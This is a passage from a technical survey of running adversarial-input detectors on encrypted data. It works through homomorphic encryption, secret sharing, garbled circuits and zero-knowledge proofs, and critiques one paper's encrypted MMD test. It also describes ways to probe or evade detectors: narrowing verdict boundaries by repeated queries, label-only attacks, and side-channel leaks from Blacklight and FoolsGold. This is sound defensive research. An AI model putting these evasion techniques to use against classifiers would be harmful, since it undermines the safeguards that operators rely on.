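E(m) = (1 + N)ᵐ × uᴺ mod N²

where "mod N²" means the remainder after division by N². Real keys have hundreds of digits, but N = 3 × 5 = 15 is enough to show the arithmetic, with N² = 225:

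- Encrypting 3 with u = 2 gives 53.
- Encrypting 4 with u = 7 gives 223.
- Multiplying the two gives 11,819, which leaves a remainder of 119.
- Decrypting 119 gives 7.

The product works because it equals (1 + N)³⁺⁴ × (2 × 7)ᴺ, which encrypts 7 with the random number 14. Encrypting 3 again with u = 7 gives 28 instead of 53, so the server can't recognise repeated values.

Raising a ciphertext to a power multiplies the encrypted number by the exponent. Here 53² leaves a remainder of 109, which decrypts to 6. A server that knows the weights of a linear classifier can therefore compute the weighted sum of encrypted features without help. It can't multiply two encrypted numbers or check whether a score exceeds a threshold without exchanging messages with the key holder.

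Other schemes can multiply ciphertexts as well as add them. *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes BFV and BGV, which calculate exactly on whole numbers, from CKKS, which handles decimals with small errors. Under CKKS, 1.5 × 2.0 might come back as 3.0000001. Such a small error hardly matters unless a suspicion score is so close to the threshold that the error could change the verdict.

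Multiplications also add noise to the ciphertext, so the faster versions of these schemes allow only a fixed number in a row. Computing x⁸ by squaring three times uses three of them. Maximums, medians and comparisons are harder because they aren't built from addition and multiplication, and developers usually replace them with polynomials that are accurate only over a chosen range. A Mahalanobis distance to a known class mean suits this kind of encryption because it consists of sums and products, but picking the nearest class requires comparisons. Median smoothing and nearest-neighbour searches fit badly because they depend on many comparisons.

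Encrypted computation is slow. Ren and colleagues cite 250 seconds for CryptoNets, an early system, to run a small digit classifier. They instead send the data owner the model to run, with only its most important parts encrypted, which cuts time and memory by up to 97% compared with encrypting the whole model. The owner can read the unencrypted parts, which might be acceptable for a detector if the owner is honest but would help a client who wants to attack it.

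### Splitting numbers into shares

Secret sharing hides a number by splitting it between two parties. To hide 7, its owner picks a random number, say 12, gives it to one server and gives −5 to the other. Real systems work with remainders, so each share alone is equally likely to be any value and reveals nothing about the number.

Addition is almost free. If the owner splits 4 into −9 and 13, each server adds its own two shares and gets 3 or 8, which together make 11. Multiplication requires some preparation. Before the inputs arrive, the servers obtain shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c, a set known as a Beaver triple. Suppose a = 5, b = 9 and c = 45. To multiply 7 by 4, the servers reveal 7 − a = 2 and 4 − b = −5, which disclose nothing because neither server knows a or b. Then

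7 × 4 = c + 2b − 5a + 2 × (−5) = 45 + 18 − 25 − 10 = 28

Each server can compute its share of this sum from its shares of a, b and c. Every multiplication uses a new triple and requires some communication. *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) compares the tools on multiplying a private list of N numbers by a private N × N table, the basic operation in a neural network. Communication grows with N² under secret sharing but only with N under homomorphic encryption, where the server has to do most of the computation.

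### Garbled circuits

Andrew Yao devised garbled circuits, which break a calculation into simple gates such as AND and OR. One party creates two random keys for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1, and uses them to encrypt each gate's truth table. In an AND gate, for example, the row "1 and 0 gives 0" contains the output wire's 0 key, encrypted with the first input wire's 1 key and the second's 0 key. The second party holds one key per input wire, so it can decrypt only one row of each gate, and it can't tell which value its keys stand for. It gets the keys for its own input through oblivious transfer, a protocol that lets a receiver take one of two messages without the sender learning which.

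Comparing two numbers takes few gates. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about 2,000, according to Gupta and colleagues, so a single weighted sum over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture would need about six million. Their spam filter therefore uses each tool for what it does cheaply:

1. The provider encrypts the filter's weights with additive encryption and sends them to the recipient.
2. The recipient computes the email's encrypted score and adds a random mask. A score of 40 with a mask of 913 becomes 953.
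3. The provider decrypts 953, which reveals nothing about the score.
4. A garbled circuit takes 953 from the provider and 913 from the recipient, subtracts, compares the result with the threshold and outputs the verdict.

Gupta and colleagues estimate that this uses up to 5.4 times the resources of ordinary filtering. The recipient also needs several hundred megabytes of storage and several hundred milliseconds of processing per email. Even the few comparisons left to the garbled circuit were a bottleneck.

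Gupta and colleagues also did not implement the original filter's protection against spammers who hide a short message in a long harmless text, because leaving it out changed accuracy only slightly. But average accuracy is weak evidence of how well a filter resists spammers who exploit that gap, so a private version of a filter may be easier to evade than the original even when its accuracy is about the same.

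Neural networks need more time and communication. Balla's system combines homomorphic encryption for the weighted sums with secret sharing for the comparisons, and classifies one ImageNet photograph with a small network in 2.8 seconds, using 420 MiB of communication. Feature squeezing runs the classifier four times on a colour photograph. If each run used the same time and communication, the four runs would take about 11 seconds and 1.6 GiB, and the median filter would add to both.

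### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware decrypts the input inside a protected part of a processor, which the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The calculation runs on unencrypted numbers, so medians and comparisons take no extra computation and almost any detector can run there. Balla notes that Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have chosen this approach for private AI services. Users have to trust the hardware's maker and accept that attackers may extract secrets through side channels, such as the processor's timing or power use.

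*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a system that uses small trusted modules to check the inputs to a larger calculation. The modules pick a random number, say 12, and an owner whose input is 7 sends the difference, −5. The machines that do most of the calculation receive only −5. The modules can reconstruct 7, and they stop the calculation if the input is outside the permitted range or fails another agreed check. A detector could in principle be one of those checks.

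### Semi-honest and malicious parties

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. Lindell and Pinkas, in *An Efficient Protocol for Secure Two-Party Computation*, note that Yao's original protocol is secure only against semi-honest parties, and they build a version that is secure against malicious ones. Homomorphic encryption has a similar limitation. It hides the input but can't verify that the server ran the right model, as *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) observes. A malicious server could skip the detector to save computing time and report that every input had passed.

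A protocol secure against malicious parties doesn't stop adversarial inputs, because its guarantees cover how the parties calculate and leave them free to choose what they enter. *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* (2021) illustrates this with the problem that Yao used to introduce the subject, in which two millionaires find out who is richer without revealing their wealth. Either millionaire can lie about the amount. Similarly, a client can enter an altered photograph and then follow every step, and even a protocol with the strongest security will compute the wrong class. Parties who want the input checked have to make the check part of the calculation.

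### Proving that an input passed

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an example from *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), a citizen proves that their income is below $30,000 without disclosing the income. A client could use the same technique to prove that a suspicion score is below a threshold:

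1. The service gives clients the detector and publishes a commitment to it, a short value that fits only that version.
2. The client publishes a commitment to its input, which hides the input but prevents the client from changing it.
3. The client runs the detector and produces a proof that the committed input scores below the threshold on the committed detector.
4. The service checks the proof and then classifies the encrypted input. The proof must also cover the encryption, or the client could prove that one picture passed and submit another.

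Detectors that add random noise must prevent the client from choosing it, because a dishonest client would choose noise that lets its input through. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) solves this problem for a different task, collecting statistics with differential privacy. The client commits to its input and a random contribution before the server reveals a second contribution, and the calculation uses both contributions. A detector could take its noise from the same procedure, as long as the service limits how often a client may start again after an unlucky draw.

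The larger difficulty is that the client must know the detector to produce the proof. An attacker can then search offline for an adversarial input that passes the detector, and produce a valid proof for it. If the detector uses the classifier's activations or predictions, the service must also give the client the classifier, and the client then no longer needs the service.

Making a proof also takes far longer than the calculation it covers. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) notes that checking a proof usually takes much less computation than making one. In most of this research, the service makes the proof and the client checks it, but a client proving that its input is acceptable would have to do the heavier computation. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that a system called zkCNN took 88.3 seconds to prove one run of VGG-16, an image network, and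 produced a 341 KB proof. More processors don't necessarily help. *zkComposer* (2026) reports that one system for language models stopped getting faster beyond 16 parallel threads on a machine with 192 cores. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates proofs for the largest models as still needing research and development, and reports that none of the four vendors it studied offered them.

No published system appears to prove that an input passed a learned detector of adversarial inputs. The closest systems enforce network rules, which are much simpler than a neural network. In 2022, Grubbs, Arun and colleagues introduced "zero-knowledge middleboxes", which let a client prove that its encrypted traffic complies with a policy, such as a ban on looking up certain websites. In *Zombie*, Zhang, DeStefano and colleagues brought the idea to what they call the verge of practicality, partly by preparing most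 of each proof while the connection is idle.

### What the verdict reveals

Even a perfect protocol reveals the detector's output. That may be a single bit, but it depends on private data, and whoever supplies a hidden detector chooses what the bit reveals. A mail provider could give large weights to a few names, so that the verdict shows whether a message mentions them. Gupta and colleagues defend against cheating in the protocol but not against this misuse, though they keep the outputs short and let worried users opt out. Giving the verdict only to the recipient would also help, but a server that faces attacking clients needs the verdict to refuse their inputs. The server then also learns which honest clients were flagged, and a flag on a hospital's input could mean that a patient's scan is unusual.

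Clients can also use verdicts to find a point where the verdict changes. An attacker can test an equal blend of an accepted picture and a rejected one, then keep halving the interval that contains the change. Ten verdicts narrow that interval to about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures.

The leak is worse when the verdict depends on other people's data, as it does with Blacklight's shared store of fingerprints. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, sent Blacklight 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures that simulated users had already submitted and 1,000 that they had not. Blacklight's rejections distinguished the two groups without error. The researchers suggest, but did not test, rejecting a query only after a randomly chosen number of similar ones. This would also let an attacker send more queries before the first rejection.

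They found a related leak in models that several owners train together. FoolsGold, a defence against poisoning, reduces the influence of participants whose contributions resemble each other, because they may be one attacker using several names. To find out whether a certain person is taking part, a spy joins with photographs similar to that person's. If the person is taking part, FoolsGold suppresses both contributions and the model fails to improve on the spy's photographs. This test detected whether the person was taking part with 85% accuracy, averaged over ten runs, compared with 67.5% for a strong attack that did not exploit the defence.

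An attacker can combine many small leaks to recover whole records. In another of their experiments, a filter stopped a language model from repeating listed passages from its training data. The researchers added 1,000 private keys to the filter's list, to imitate a model that had been trained on them. They reconstructed about 90% of the keys by observing what the filter blocked, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. An adversarial-input detector doesn't usually hold such secrets, but one that stores fingerprints of users' inputs gives the same kind of yes-or-no answer about those inputs.

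## Running a statistical test on encrypted batches

A test that compares incoming inputs with trusted ones needs no access to the classifier, so it is a natural candidate for encrypted data. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues adapted Grosse and colleagues' maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test for Paillier's encryption. They describe their work as the first on adversarial inputs in a private setting.

In the spam example, the police have a suspect's encrypted mail compared with harmless messages to find infected computers that send spam from people's accounts without their knowledge. Each message is a list of numbers.

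The example doesn't suit the test very well. The MMD responds to any difference between two sets, and one person's ordinary mail differs from a collection of other people's in language, subject and length. The test might therefore raise an alarm even if the suspect's mail contains no spam. The police also supply a collection of known spam, which could help to distinguish spam from ordinary mail that is merely different, but the protocol compares the suspect's mail only with the harmless collection.

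### Four parties, or two

The protocol involves a data server and a key holder in addition to the mail server and the police, and all four are semi-honest. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues note that in the spam example the mail server could also hold the key and the police could also run the data server. This arrangement looks safer because the emails' owner keeps the only key and there are no two outside companies that could collude.

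The protocol requires an honest mail server. A malicious provider could submit harmless records for the test and use different ones afterwards, because the protocol doesn't tie the tested batch to later inputs.

### From encrypted records to a verdict

The data server holds m trusted records and n suspect ones, all encrypted, and works with the key holder as follows:

1. **Distances.** For every pair of records, compute the squared distance X·X − 2X·Y + Y·Y, where X·Y means multiplying matching features and adding the products. Paillier's scheme can't multiply two encrypted numbers, so the servers use masks. To multiply 7 by 4, the data server adds 12 to one and 20 to the other. The key holder decrypts 19 and 24 and returns an encryption of their product, 456. The data server knows the masks, so it can subtract the surplus of 428 under encryption, which leaves 28.
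2. **Similarities.** The kernel turns each squared distance D into a similarity, which means using D as an exponent. To compute 2³ with the 3 encrypted, the data server adds a mask of 4. The key holder decrypts 7 and returns an encryption of 2⁷ = 128, and the data server divides by 2⁴ to get 8. Real masks are 112 bits longer than the numbers they hide, so the key holder learns practically nothing.
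3. **The MMD in whole numbers.** With the kernel width fixed at 1, the similarity is e^(−1/2), about 0.6065, raised to the power D. Paillier's scheme needs whole numbers, so the protocol shortens 0.6065 to t decimal places. With t = 2 it becomes 60/100, and the similarity becomes 60ᴰ/100ᴰ. Multiplying every term by a common denominator then removes the fractions.
4. **Comparison.** A further protocol compares the encrypted total with a threshold. An encrypted 0 means that the batch is suspicious.

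The printed protocol contains two mistakes. The MMD subtracts the similarity between the two sets, but the last formula adds it, so two similar sets would score higher than two different ones. The main text also omits a factor of m²n² from the threshold. This factor is 36 million for 120 trusted records and a batch of 50. Both mistakes are easy to correct because an earlier formula has the right sign and the appendix includes the missing factor.

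### Where the runtimes come from

Sheikhalishahi and colleagues report that the test takes 0.5 hours with 20 features per record and 288 hours with 200. They also give a formula for the number of operations. With k features, it is

(m² + mn + n²) × [(6k + 21) additions + (4k + 20) encryptions + (k + 6) decryptions + (2k + 6) exponentiations]

plus a small amount for the final comparison. An exponentiation here raises a ciphertext to a power. On their machine, a million additions took 8.3 seconds, a million encryptions 5.6 and a million decryptions 9. They count an exponentiation as 200 additions, or 1.66 milliseconds.

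For 20 features, 120 trusted records and a batch of 50, the formula covers 22,900 pairs. Each takes

141 × 8.3 + 100 × 5.6 + 26 × 9 + 46 × 1,660 = 78,324 microseconds

The total is 1,794 seconds, or 0.50 hours. For 200 features and 1,200 trusted records, the same calculation gives 0.69 seconds for each of 1,502,500 pairs, or 288 hours. Both results match the reported runtimes, so the published times appear to be estimates from the formula rather than measurements of complete runs. This fits the paper's statement that its authors implemented the individual operations.

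Much of the increase comes from a rule of thumb that sets the number of trusted records at six times the number of features. With 200 features but only 120 trusted records, the estimate would be 4.4 hours. The formula also counts most pairs twice, even though the distance from X to Y equals the distance from Y to X. Counting each pair once would reduce the total from 22,900 to 14,365.

### Decryption in nine microseconds

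The unit timings are harder to accept because they show encryption taking less time than addition. *Intel Paillier Cryptosystem Library* (Kim and Jin, 2022) explains that in Paillier's scheme, adding two encrypted numbers takes one multiplication, while encrypting a number means raising a random number to an exponent as long as the key. Encryption should therefore be far slower than addition.

Precomputation could explain this. In *Paillier Cryptosystem Optimisations for Homomorphic Computation*, Ryšavá and Ricci measured 2.17 milliseconds for an encryption with a 2,048-bit key, and only 0.009 milliseconds when they had computed the slow parts beforehand. But decryption depends on the ciphertext that arrives, and theirs still took about 2 milliseconds. Even the dedicated circuit that Huang, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cost-Effective Optimization and Implementation of the CRT-Paillier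 Decryption Algorithm for Enhanced Performance* needs 0.577 milliseconds. That is 64 times the 9 microseconds that Sheikhalishahi and colleagues report with a key twice as long, at 4,096 bits.

All these benchmarks use 2,048-bit keys, so any figure for 4,096 bits is an extrapolation. In tests of the Python library *LightPHE* (2024), doubling the key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits made encryption and decryption about seven times slower. Another sevenfold increase would bring Ryšavá and Ricci's times to roughly 15 milliseconds per operation, over 1,500 times the reported decryption time.

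The paper's own addition time leads to a similar figure. Decryption raises a ciphertext to an exponent of about 4,096 bits, which takes about 6,100 multiplications by the usual method. At 8.3 microseconds each, they take 51 milliseconds, and a standard shortcut reduces that to perhaps 13. The addition time is plausible, since *A Practical Scheme for Two-Party Private Linear Least Squares* (2019) reports 5 microseconds for a modular multiplication.

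Putting 15 milliseconds into the formula gives these estimates for a batch of 50:

| Features | Trusted records | Paper's timings | Decryption at 15 ms | Decryption and encryption at 15 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 0.5 hours | 3 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 50 | 300 | 5.4 hours | 30 hours | 5 days |
| 100 | 600 | 38 hours | 9 days | 37 days |
| 200 | 1,200 | 12 days | 66 days | 280 days |

The fourth column assumes that the parties prepare their encryptions in advance. Many processors could share the work, because the pairs are independent.

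These figures exclude communication. With a 4,096-bit key, each ciphertext takes up 1,024 bytes. The smallest test needs 595,400 decryptions, so the data server would have to send the key holder about 610 MB. For the largest test, it would have to send 317 GB. The paper assumes that the key holder has limited storage and computing power, yet the key holder has to do all the decrypting. *Encrypted machine learning of molecular quantum properties* (2022), which uses another kind of two-party computation, names data transfer as the main bottleneck.

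### Clean batches exceed the threshold

Sheikhalishahi and colleagues measured only the computing resources the encrypted test uses. They say they rely on Grosse and colleagues for evidence that the test detects adversarial inputs. They could have checked detection without encryption, because the whole-number formula should give the same result on unencrypted data. This check would probably have exposed two problems. The calculations that show these problems are not in the paper, but they use its formulas and smallest setting, with 120 trusted records and a batch of 50.

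The paper leaves the choice of threshold to an expert but gives about 0.05 as typical. As calculated earlier, two clean sets of these sizes have an MMD of about 0.12 at an average similarity of 0.5, so the detector would flag nearly every clean batch. Even with unlimited trusted data, a clean batch of 50 would have an MMD of about 0.10. At the largest sizes in the paper, 1,200 and 90, the MMD would still be 0.08.

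The fixed kernel width worsens the problem. If records typically lie at a squared distance of 10, their similarity at width 1 is only 0.007, and the MMD of a clean batch rises to 0.17. A threshold of 0.05 would exceed the clean average only if the average similarity were above 0.91. With whole-number features, most records would have to be identical to reach that level.

The 0.05 may have come from the permutation test, where it is the usual cutoff for a p-value. But a p-value is a share of shuffles and doesn't measure how large the distance is.

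The paper also lowers the threshold to account for rounding 0.6065. If α is the intended threshold, d the rounded number and δ the rounding step, the new threshold is √(α² − 2dδ). When α is 0.05, α² is 0.0025. Rounding to two decimal places makes 2dδ about 0.012, so the expression under the square root is negative. The formula therefore needs at least three decimal places, and using three lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.036.

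### Numbers too large for the key

The other problem is the common denominator, which the paper defines as 10ᵗ raised to the sum of all the distances. If the mean squared distance over the 22,900 pairs is 10, the sum is 229,000. With t = 2, the denominator is 100²²⁹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 1.5 million bits long.

With a 4,096-bit key, the encryption can handle numbers of up to 4,096 bits. Anything larger wraps around to zero and starts again, leaving only a remainder. The protocol would compare this remainder with the threshold, so its verdict would be unrelated to the MMD. The numbers would fit only if all the distances added up to about 600 or less, an average of under 0.03 per pair. Faster hardware wouldn't prevent the overflow, and a key of 1.5 million bits would be far too slow.

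### A version that could work

The denominator only has to be large enough for the most distant pair. If no squared distance D exceeds 50, multiplying every similarity by 100⁵⁰ turns 60ᴰ/100ᴰ into 60ᴰ × 100⁵⁰⁻ᴰ, which is always a whole number. The multiplier needs about 332 bits and the weighted total needs fewer than 360 bits, so a 4,096-bit key has ample room.

The parties have to agree on the limit in advance because the distances are secret. This is easy with yes-or-no features, since the squared distance is the number of features that differ, which can't exceed the total number of features. A 4,096-bit key can handle a limit of about 600. Twenty features with values from 0 to 9 could have a squared distance as high as 1,620, so the parties would need coarser values or a different fraction.

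The parties can choose the fraction more freely than the paper suggests. Replacing 0.6065 with 0.60 gives exactly the similarities of a Gaussian kernel with a width of 0.99 instead of 1, so if the parties adopt that width, they have no approximation error to correct. They could also choose 15/16, which gives a width of 2.8 and a similarity of 0.52 at a squared distance of 10. This fraction needs only 200 bits for a limit of 50.

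Records with decimals need a similar adjustment. The paper recommends rounding them and multiplying by a power of ten, but the width then has to grow with the features. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies squared distances by 100. With the width still at 1, two records that were a distance of 1 apart would have a similarity of e⁻⁵⁰, and the MMD would be the same for almost any data.

A permutation test would replace the fixed threshold. Shuffling records between the groups changes which similarities count as within-group or between-group, but not their values, so the data server can compute them once and reuse them. A pooled set of 170 records has 28,900 pairs, counting both orders. Each shuffle therefore takes at most 28,900 additions, or 0.24 seconds at the paper's timing, plus a comparison with the original MMD. Excluding the comparisons, 1,000 shuffles would take about 4 minutes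 and 10,000 would take about 40 minutes.

The paper's formula counts an encryption and a decryption for every bit compared. At 15 milliseconds per operation, comparing two 360-bit totals would take almost 11 seconds, far longer than the shuffle. The masked comparison in a garbled circuit that Gupta and colleagues used for their spam filter would need one decryption and a circuit smaller than one for a single 32-bit multiplication. The parties should also keep the result of each comparison hidden and reveal only whether the final count is below 5%, because the individual results would disclose more about the emails than the verdict does.

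The two-party version saves even more. The police can compute similarities among their own records without encryption, and the mail server can do the same for the suspect's records. Only the 6,000 mixed pairs, which contain one record from each side, need encryption. The police know one record in each pair, so they can compute the encrypted distance without help, as in a linear classifier with known weights. The mail server then decrypts one masked number per pair, or 6,000 instead of 595,400. If each encryption or decryption takes 15 milliseconds and each full-length exponentiation takes 51, the mixed similarities would take about 8 minutes on one processor. This is an estimate from operation counts, because nobody appears to have built this version.

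With these repairs, the encrypted test would give the same verdict as the unencrypted one, which still misses very small changes and attacks scattered among clean inputs. One proposed improvement, from Zhou and colleagues, is to compare the spread of the two sets. The data server could do this with numbers it already has, because the spread depends only on the average similarity within each set. But their test works on features from inside a classifier, so the data owner would have to run that part of the classifier before encrypting, or the parties would have to run it under encryption.

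### Newer ways to compare hidden data

No later system appears to run a two-sample test for adversarial inputs on encrypted data. The closest work, *Secure Change-Point Detection for Time Series under Homomorphic Encryption* (Mazzone, Micali and Pronesti, 2026), describes a method for finding when a series of measurements changes. With a million encrypted points, the method takes under two minutes to find a change in the mean and under three to find a change in variance or frequency. It uses CKKS, the scheme for encrypted decimals, which processes whole lists of numbers at once. The server works without a separate key holder, and only the client can decrypt the result.

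The method is fast partly because it doesn't compare all pairs. It divides the series into blocks and reduces each block to one number, such as its mean. After each block, it measures how far the running total of these numbers is from what it would be if nothing had changed. For example, block means of 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3 add up to 12, so an even series would grow by 2 per block. The actual totals fall behind by 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The gap is largest after the third block, so the method places the change there.

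Finding the largest gap requires comparisons, which CKKS doesn't support directly. Mazzone and colleagues approximate them by repeatedly applying two polynomials to the difference between two numbers, which pushes it towards 1 or −1. For example, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.43, then 0.97, then almost exactly 1. A difference of 0.001 would need three more rounds, so comparing closer numbers takes more computation.

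A data owner could use this method to watch a stream of suspicion scores for the start of an attack. But each score is a single number, while the MMD test compares whole records. The method also assumes that a change occurred and looks for the most likely moment. Even a series with no attack has a largest gap, so a detector would still need a threshold or a permutation test to decide whether the gap is statistically significant.

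CKKS could also compute the MMD's similarities. If x is the squared distance divided by 2w², the similarity e⁻ˣ is close to (1 − x/64)⁶⁴, which takes only six squarings. At x = 0.5, the approximation gives 0.605 and the true value is 0.607. But the approximation fails for distant records. At x = 128, it gives (−1)⁶⁴ = 1, as if the two records were identical. An attacker who knew this could place inputs at that distance, so the protocol would also have to check that the encrypted features lie in the permitted range.

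Other designs avoid computing similarities under encryption. In *A Differentially Private Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2018), two data owners, who trust nobody, agree on a kernel and a few fixed points called test locations. Each owner computes how similar its records are to these points and releases only summary figures, with random noise added for privacy. A tester computes the test statistic and p-value from these summaries. With 170 records and five locations, the owners would compute 850 similarities on unencrypted data. They could encrypt the summaries instead of adding noise, which would leave very little to compute under encryption. However, the test uses only the records' similarities to those few points, so an attacker who knew the points could try to build a batch with the right average similarity to each one.

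*ESCAPED* (2020) computes dot products between the records of several owners, for use in kernel methods. The owners exchange randomly masked data, and a separate party combines the results and obtains the unmasked products. That party could compute every distance and run thousands of shuffles at normal speed. It would also see which emails are near-copies, information that Sheikhalishahi and colleagues keep hidden. The protocol protects the owners from each other if they are semi-honest, and from a malicious central party as long as it doesn't collude with any of them.

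Related work on encrypted learning gives some idea of the current computational overhead. *Evaluation of Privacy-aware Support Vector Machine (SVM) Learning using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) found that classification was about 1,000 times slower under CKKS than on plain data, with similar accuracy (96.7%). *Practical Privacy-Preserving Gaussian Process Regression via Secret Sharing* (2023) applies secret sharing to another kernel method, again for semi-honest parties.

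Encrypted anomaly detection also exists for industrial control, where an attacker may tamper with sensor readings on their way to a controller. *Anomaly Detection with LWE Encrypted Control* (2025) notes that encryption hides the readings from the attacker but also makes anomalies harder to detect. Its detector works on the encrypted data, using the received reading and a prediction of that reading. A controller can make this prediction because it has a model of the machine, but a mail server has no comparable way to predict the next email.

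## Checking single encrypted inputs during classification

A protocol that computes a class from hidden data can also compute a suspicion score, so a detector can check an input without the server reading it. Most detectors that judge one input at a time need the classifier's activations or predictions, which the server can't read in private inference. Xue, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data*, concluded that most defences based on analysing inputs therefore don't apply, but this is true only if somebody has to look at the input.

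Few published systems deal with adversarial inputs in private inference. *PPNNI*, a 2024 journal article by He, Ren and colleagues, describes one, and its full title refers to private inference "against adversarial example attack". Such a defence doesn't necessarily involve a detector, because it can also work by making the classifier harder to fool.

### Releasing the label only if the input passes

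Jeong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Jaguar*, describe a recent system that uses homomorphic encryption for a network's weighted sums and other two-party protocols for its comparisons. Between layers, the client and the server each hold one share of every activation. A detector could use those shares as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the hidden input and keep the shares of the activations that the detector needs.
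2. Compute the suspicion score from them.
3. Compare the score with the threshold. The result is a hidden bit v, which is 1 for a clean input and 0 for a flagged one.
4. Find the class with the highest score and keep its number y hidden too. Class numbers start at 1.
5. Multiply the two and reveal only the product to the client:

output = v × y

If the class is 7, the client receives 7 when the input passes and 0 when it doesn't. Gating the output this way takes one multiplication of hidden numbers.

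A client whose input is refused learns that the detector flagged it, but not which class the classifier chose, so an attacker can't tell whether the input would have fooled the classifier. This is only a small obstacle to label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump, which start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move towards the original, keeping a step only if the answer stays wrong. The attacker can treat a refusal as a failed step and try another. Returning a random class instead would hide the refusal, but at a 5% false-positive rate, one in 20 honest queries would get a meaningless answer without warning.

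If only the client learns the output, the server can't identify and close an account that collects hundreds of refusals. Revealing every verdict to the server would expose honest clients whose inputs were flagged. The protocol could instead add up the hidden verdicts over many queries and reveal only whether the refusals exceed a limit. At a 5% false-positive rate, an honest client who sends 1,000 unrelated inputs can expect about 50 refusals, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a limit of 100 would almost never affect that client.

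### What each detector has to compute

The Mahalanobis score suits this design well. The server knows the class means μ_c and the covariance matrix Σ, so it can prepare a matrix W with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹. If f is the list of hidden activations and g = Wf, the squared distance to class c is

D_c = |g|² − 2(Wμ_c)·g + |Wμ_c|²

In the earlier example, two activations had standard deviations of 10 and 1, so W divides the first by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose class A has mean (0, 0), class B has mean (20, 3), and the input's activations are (10, 1). Then g = (1, 1) and |g|² = 2. The distance to A is 2 − 0 + 0 = 2, and the distance to B is 2 − 10 + 13 = 5.

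Computing |g|² requires squaring hidden numbers, but the same result works for every class. Everything else is a weighted sum with weights the server knows, as in an ordinary network layer. The small image network ResNet-18 has 512 activations in its last hidden layer, so it needs 512 squarings, which the parties can do all at once.

The nearest class is within the threshold exactly when at least one class is. The parties can therefore compare all the distances with the threshold at the same time, add up the resulting bits and check whether the total is above zero. With 1,000 classes, this takes 1,001 comparisons but only two steps in sequence.

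Lee and colleagues' full detector requires more computation because it first moves the input a small step to reduce its distance, then combines scores from several layers. Under encryption, that step would require a backward pass and a second forward pass through the network, roughly tripling the computation.

The hidden numbers must also have enough range to hold the detection score. In Jaguar, each activation has 21 bits, nine of them for the fraction, so values run from −2,048 to just under 2,048 and then wrap around. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of training inputs from their own class means equals the number of activations, which is 512 for ResNet-18 but 2,048 for the larger ResNet-50. With Jaguar's settings, a highly suspicious score of 4,500 would wrap around to 404 and look clean. A private detector would need more bits or a smaller scale.

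Nearest-neighbour scores, such as local intrinsic dimensionality, can use the same formula with stored training examples in place of class means. The parties must then find the smallest hidden distances using a fixed pattern of comparisons, because a pattern that depended on the results would reveal something about the input. A standard sorting pattern for up to 128 distances takes 1,792 comparisons in 28 successive steps. For all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the same method takes about 4.5 million in 136 steps. Local intrinsic dimensionality also needs logarithms, which the protocol would have to approximate.

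Detectors that compare altered copies of an input need the most computation, because the classifier has to run again on every copy. Making the copies takes much less. Median smoothing, for example, can be done with ReLU, the operation max(0, x) that neural networks constantly compute. The larger of two numbers a and b is b + max(0, a − b), so one ReLU is enough to order two values, and five are enough to sort the four values in a 2 × 2 window. Smoothing a standard 224 × 224 colour photograph this way takes about 750,000 ReLUs. The protocol has to make the copies itself, because a dishonest client could submit copies that don't match the original.

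### An estimate for one photograph

On a fast local network, Jeong and colleagues' system classifies a photograph with ResNet-18 in 8.64 seconds and exchanges 315 MiB of data. On a slower connection with a 20-millisecond round-trip time, classification takes 15.94 seconds. ResNet-50 performs about 9.6 million ReLU operations per photograph. On the local network, these take 7.89 seconds and exchange 149 MiB, or about 0.8 microseconds and 16 bytes per operation.

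These figures allow a rough estimate of what detection would add, though nobody appears to have measured these combinations. The estimate assumes seven message exchanges for each step of comparisons, and the rows with several runs count only those runs.

| Check on ResNet-18, 1,000 classes | Classifier runs | Local network | Slower connection | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (measured) | 1 | 8.6 seconds | 16 seconds | 315 MiB |
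| Mahalanobis score, last hidden layer | 1 | about 9 seconds | about 18 seconds | slightly over 315 MiB |
| Nearest of 100 examples, last hidden layer | 1 | about 9 seconds | about 22 seconds | slightly over 315 MiB |
| Feature squeezing | 4 | 35 seconds | 64 seconds | 1.2 GiB |
| TRAIT, ten earliest copies | 11 | 95 seconds | 3 minutes | 3.4 GiB |
| TRAIT, all copies | 104 | 15 minutes | 28 minutes | 32 GiB |

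The comparisons for the Mahalanobis score take about a millisecond. On the slower connection, most of the added time is spent waiting for messages. Most of that waiting comes from hiding the label, because finding the highest of 1,000 scores takes ten sequential steps of comparisons. Median smoothing would add about 0.6 seconds to feature squeezing on the local network. Running the copies in parallel could shorten the wait for messages but wouldn't reduce the computation or the amount of data.

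A smaller network would be faster, as in the earlier estimate of about 11 seconds for feature squeezing with Balla's system. With ResNet-18, classifying a million photographs would take one pair of machines 100 days without a detector and 400 days with feature squeezing.

The Mahalanobis score takes little computation to evaluate privately, but it may not be a good detector. Tramèr showed that its published results imply a far more robust classifier than any known at the time, and encryption doesn't make those results more plausible. Private networks also often use rounded numbers and simplified activation functions, so the defender would have to recalibrate the detector on the private version.

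### Clients who change their shares

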